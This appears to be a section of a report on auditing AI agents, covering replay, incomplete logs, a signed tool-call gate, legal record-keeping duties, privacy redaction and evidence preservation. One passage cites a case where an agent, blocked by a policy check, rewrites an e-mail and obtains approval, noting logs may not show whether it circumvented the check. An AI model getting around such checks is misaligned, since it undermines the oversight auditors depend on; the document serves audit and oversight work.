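Replay also can't make up for a field that nobody recorded. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists five things an auditor needs to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it followed the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. It also gives three possible results of checking a rule against a record: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell.

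Suppose the shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $100, but its log has no field for approvals. The auditor can't tell whether a refund was never approved or the approval just wasn't recorded. Replaying the run won't help, because every replay starts from the same incomplete log.

Context can go missing in the same way. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an e-mail, a policy check blocks it, and the agent changes the text and gets a human's approval. If the log contains only the final e-mail, the auditor can't tell whether the agent worked normally or got around the check.

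Keeping better records doesn't have to slow an agent down. Nian and colleagues describe a gate that checks every tool call against the rules and writes a signed entry before the tool runs. The gate added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a typical model reply takes one to thirty seconds. The gate is their own tool, and they haven't yet done a complete audit that establishes all five things on one working system.

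The records are often incomplete. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* looked for five elements that a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trade: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link from the order to its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human intervention. The best study in the survey recorded only three. Wang and colleagues also found that developers rarely report protecting their agents' records against tampering.

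Because agents can make more decisions than people can review, the survey proposes using a second language model to help with audits. Ordinary software would keep the records, run the replays and compare the books with outside statements. The language model would then draft findings, citing the record behind each one, and a human would sign them off. This model should come from a different family than the agent's model, because two copies of one model may miss the same errors. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, but it divides the work sensibly, since a bad summary from the language model would not invalidate the replays.

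### What the law requires companies to keep

The same survey sets out the main record-keeping rules as of November 2026. Articles 12 and 19 of the EU AI Act require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial law already requires.

The Act applies in phases, so a company has to check whether the duty already covers its system. Algorithmic trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the duty may not apply directly to a trading agent. It probably doesn't apply to a shop's refund agent either.

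Financial rules are older and stricter about tampering. Since January 2023, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required broker-dealers to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail from which they can recreate any record that someone changed or deleted. EU rules for algorithmic trading, in force since 2018, require investment firms to record what their algorithms do and to monitor the algorithms in real time.

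Model risk guidance for banks varies by country. The US guidance that took effect in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI. The UK principles cover any AI model that informs business decisions. Canada's guideline explicitly names AI and takes effect in May 2027.

None of the specific duties in the survey requires a company to be able to run an AI decision again, although the survey broadly describes the aims of most of these texts as records of why an agent acted and the ability to replay it. The closest specific duty is an SEC requirement about recreating a record. A broker could recreate the record of an order perfectly and still be unable to find out whether its agent would place the same order again.

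The survey also finds that no rule prescribes a format for agents' records. Neither the AI Act nor the SEC rule specifies whether prompts, retrieved pages, memory changes and reasoning count as records a company must keep. A company might satisfy a logging duty with an entry showing that its agent called the refund tool at 10:42, which is far too little for exact replay. Companies that want to replay decisions must therefore decide for themselves what to save.

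### Privacy, secrets and deadlines

Replay works best with complete records, but under the data minimization principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, companies should hold only the personal data they need. Nian and colleagues note this conflict and suggest recording selectively, redacting or encrypting sensitive text, and storing fingerprints instead of content. They don't establish which of these leaves a record good enough for an audit.

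The usefulness of a fingerprint depends on what the company removes from the log. If the shop keeps every version of its policy page, a fingerprint in the log is enough to show which version the agent read. A fingerprint of the customer's complaint is less useful because nobody can reconstruct the complaint from it, though it can confirm that a copy supplied by the customer is genuine.

Exact replay can work with redacted text as long as the program doesn't act on the missing part. Redaction is more likely to affect causal replay, because the model reads the text again and may treat "Customer 17" differently from a named person with a detailed grievance. Encrypting the text instead avoids this problem, since an authorized auditor can recover the original, but the company still holds the personal data.

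Logs can also contain passwords, access keys and login tokens that still work, so the recorder should replace these secrets before saving anything. It should give each distinct secret its own label, so that the auditor can still tell which ones were the same. In the AppWorld run with 20 logins, a later request succeeded or failed depending on whether two tokens were identical, and replacing them all with the word "token" would have hidden that difference. For a live continuation, the auditor then needs fresh credentials that work only in the test environment.

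A provider's copy of the model calls can help the auditor check the shop's log, but the provider decides how long to keep that copy, and it may be gone if the auditor arrives months later. The shop's deletion schedule may also remove records before an audit, so the shop needs a way to exempt disputed runs. For example, it could keep full records for 90 days, then reduce them to amounts, versions and fingerprints unless someone has complained.

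After an incident, the auditor should first secure the evidence that will disappear soonest. This means stopping the shop from deleting the run's record, asking the provider for its copy, and saving the database and the policy page. If the provider is about to withdraw the model, the auditor should run live continuations next. Exact replay can wait, because it will give the same result next year if someone has kept the files and the program.
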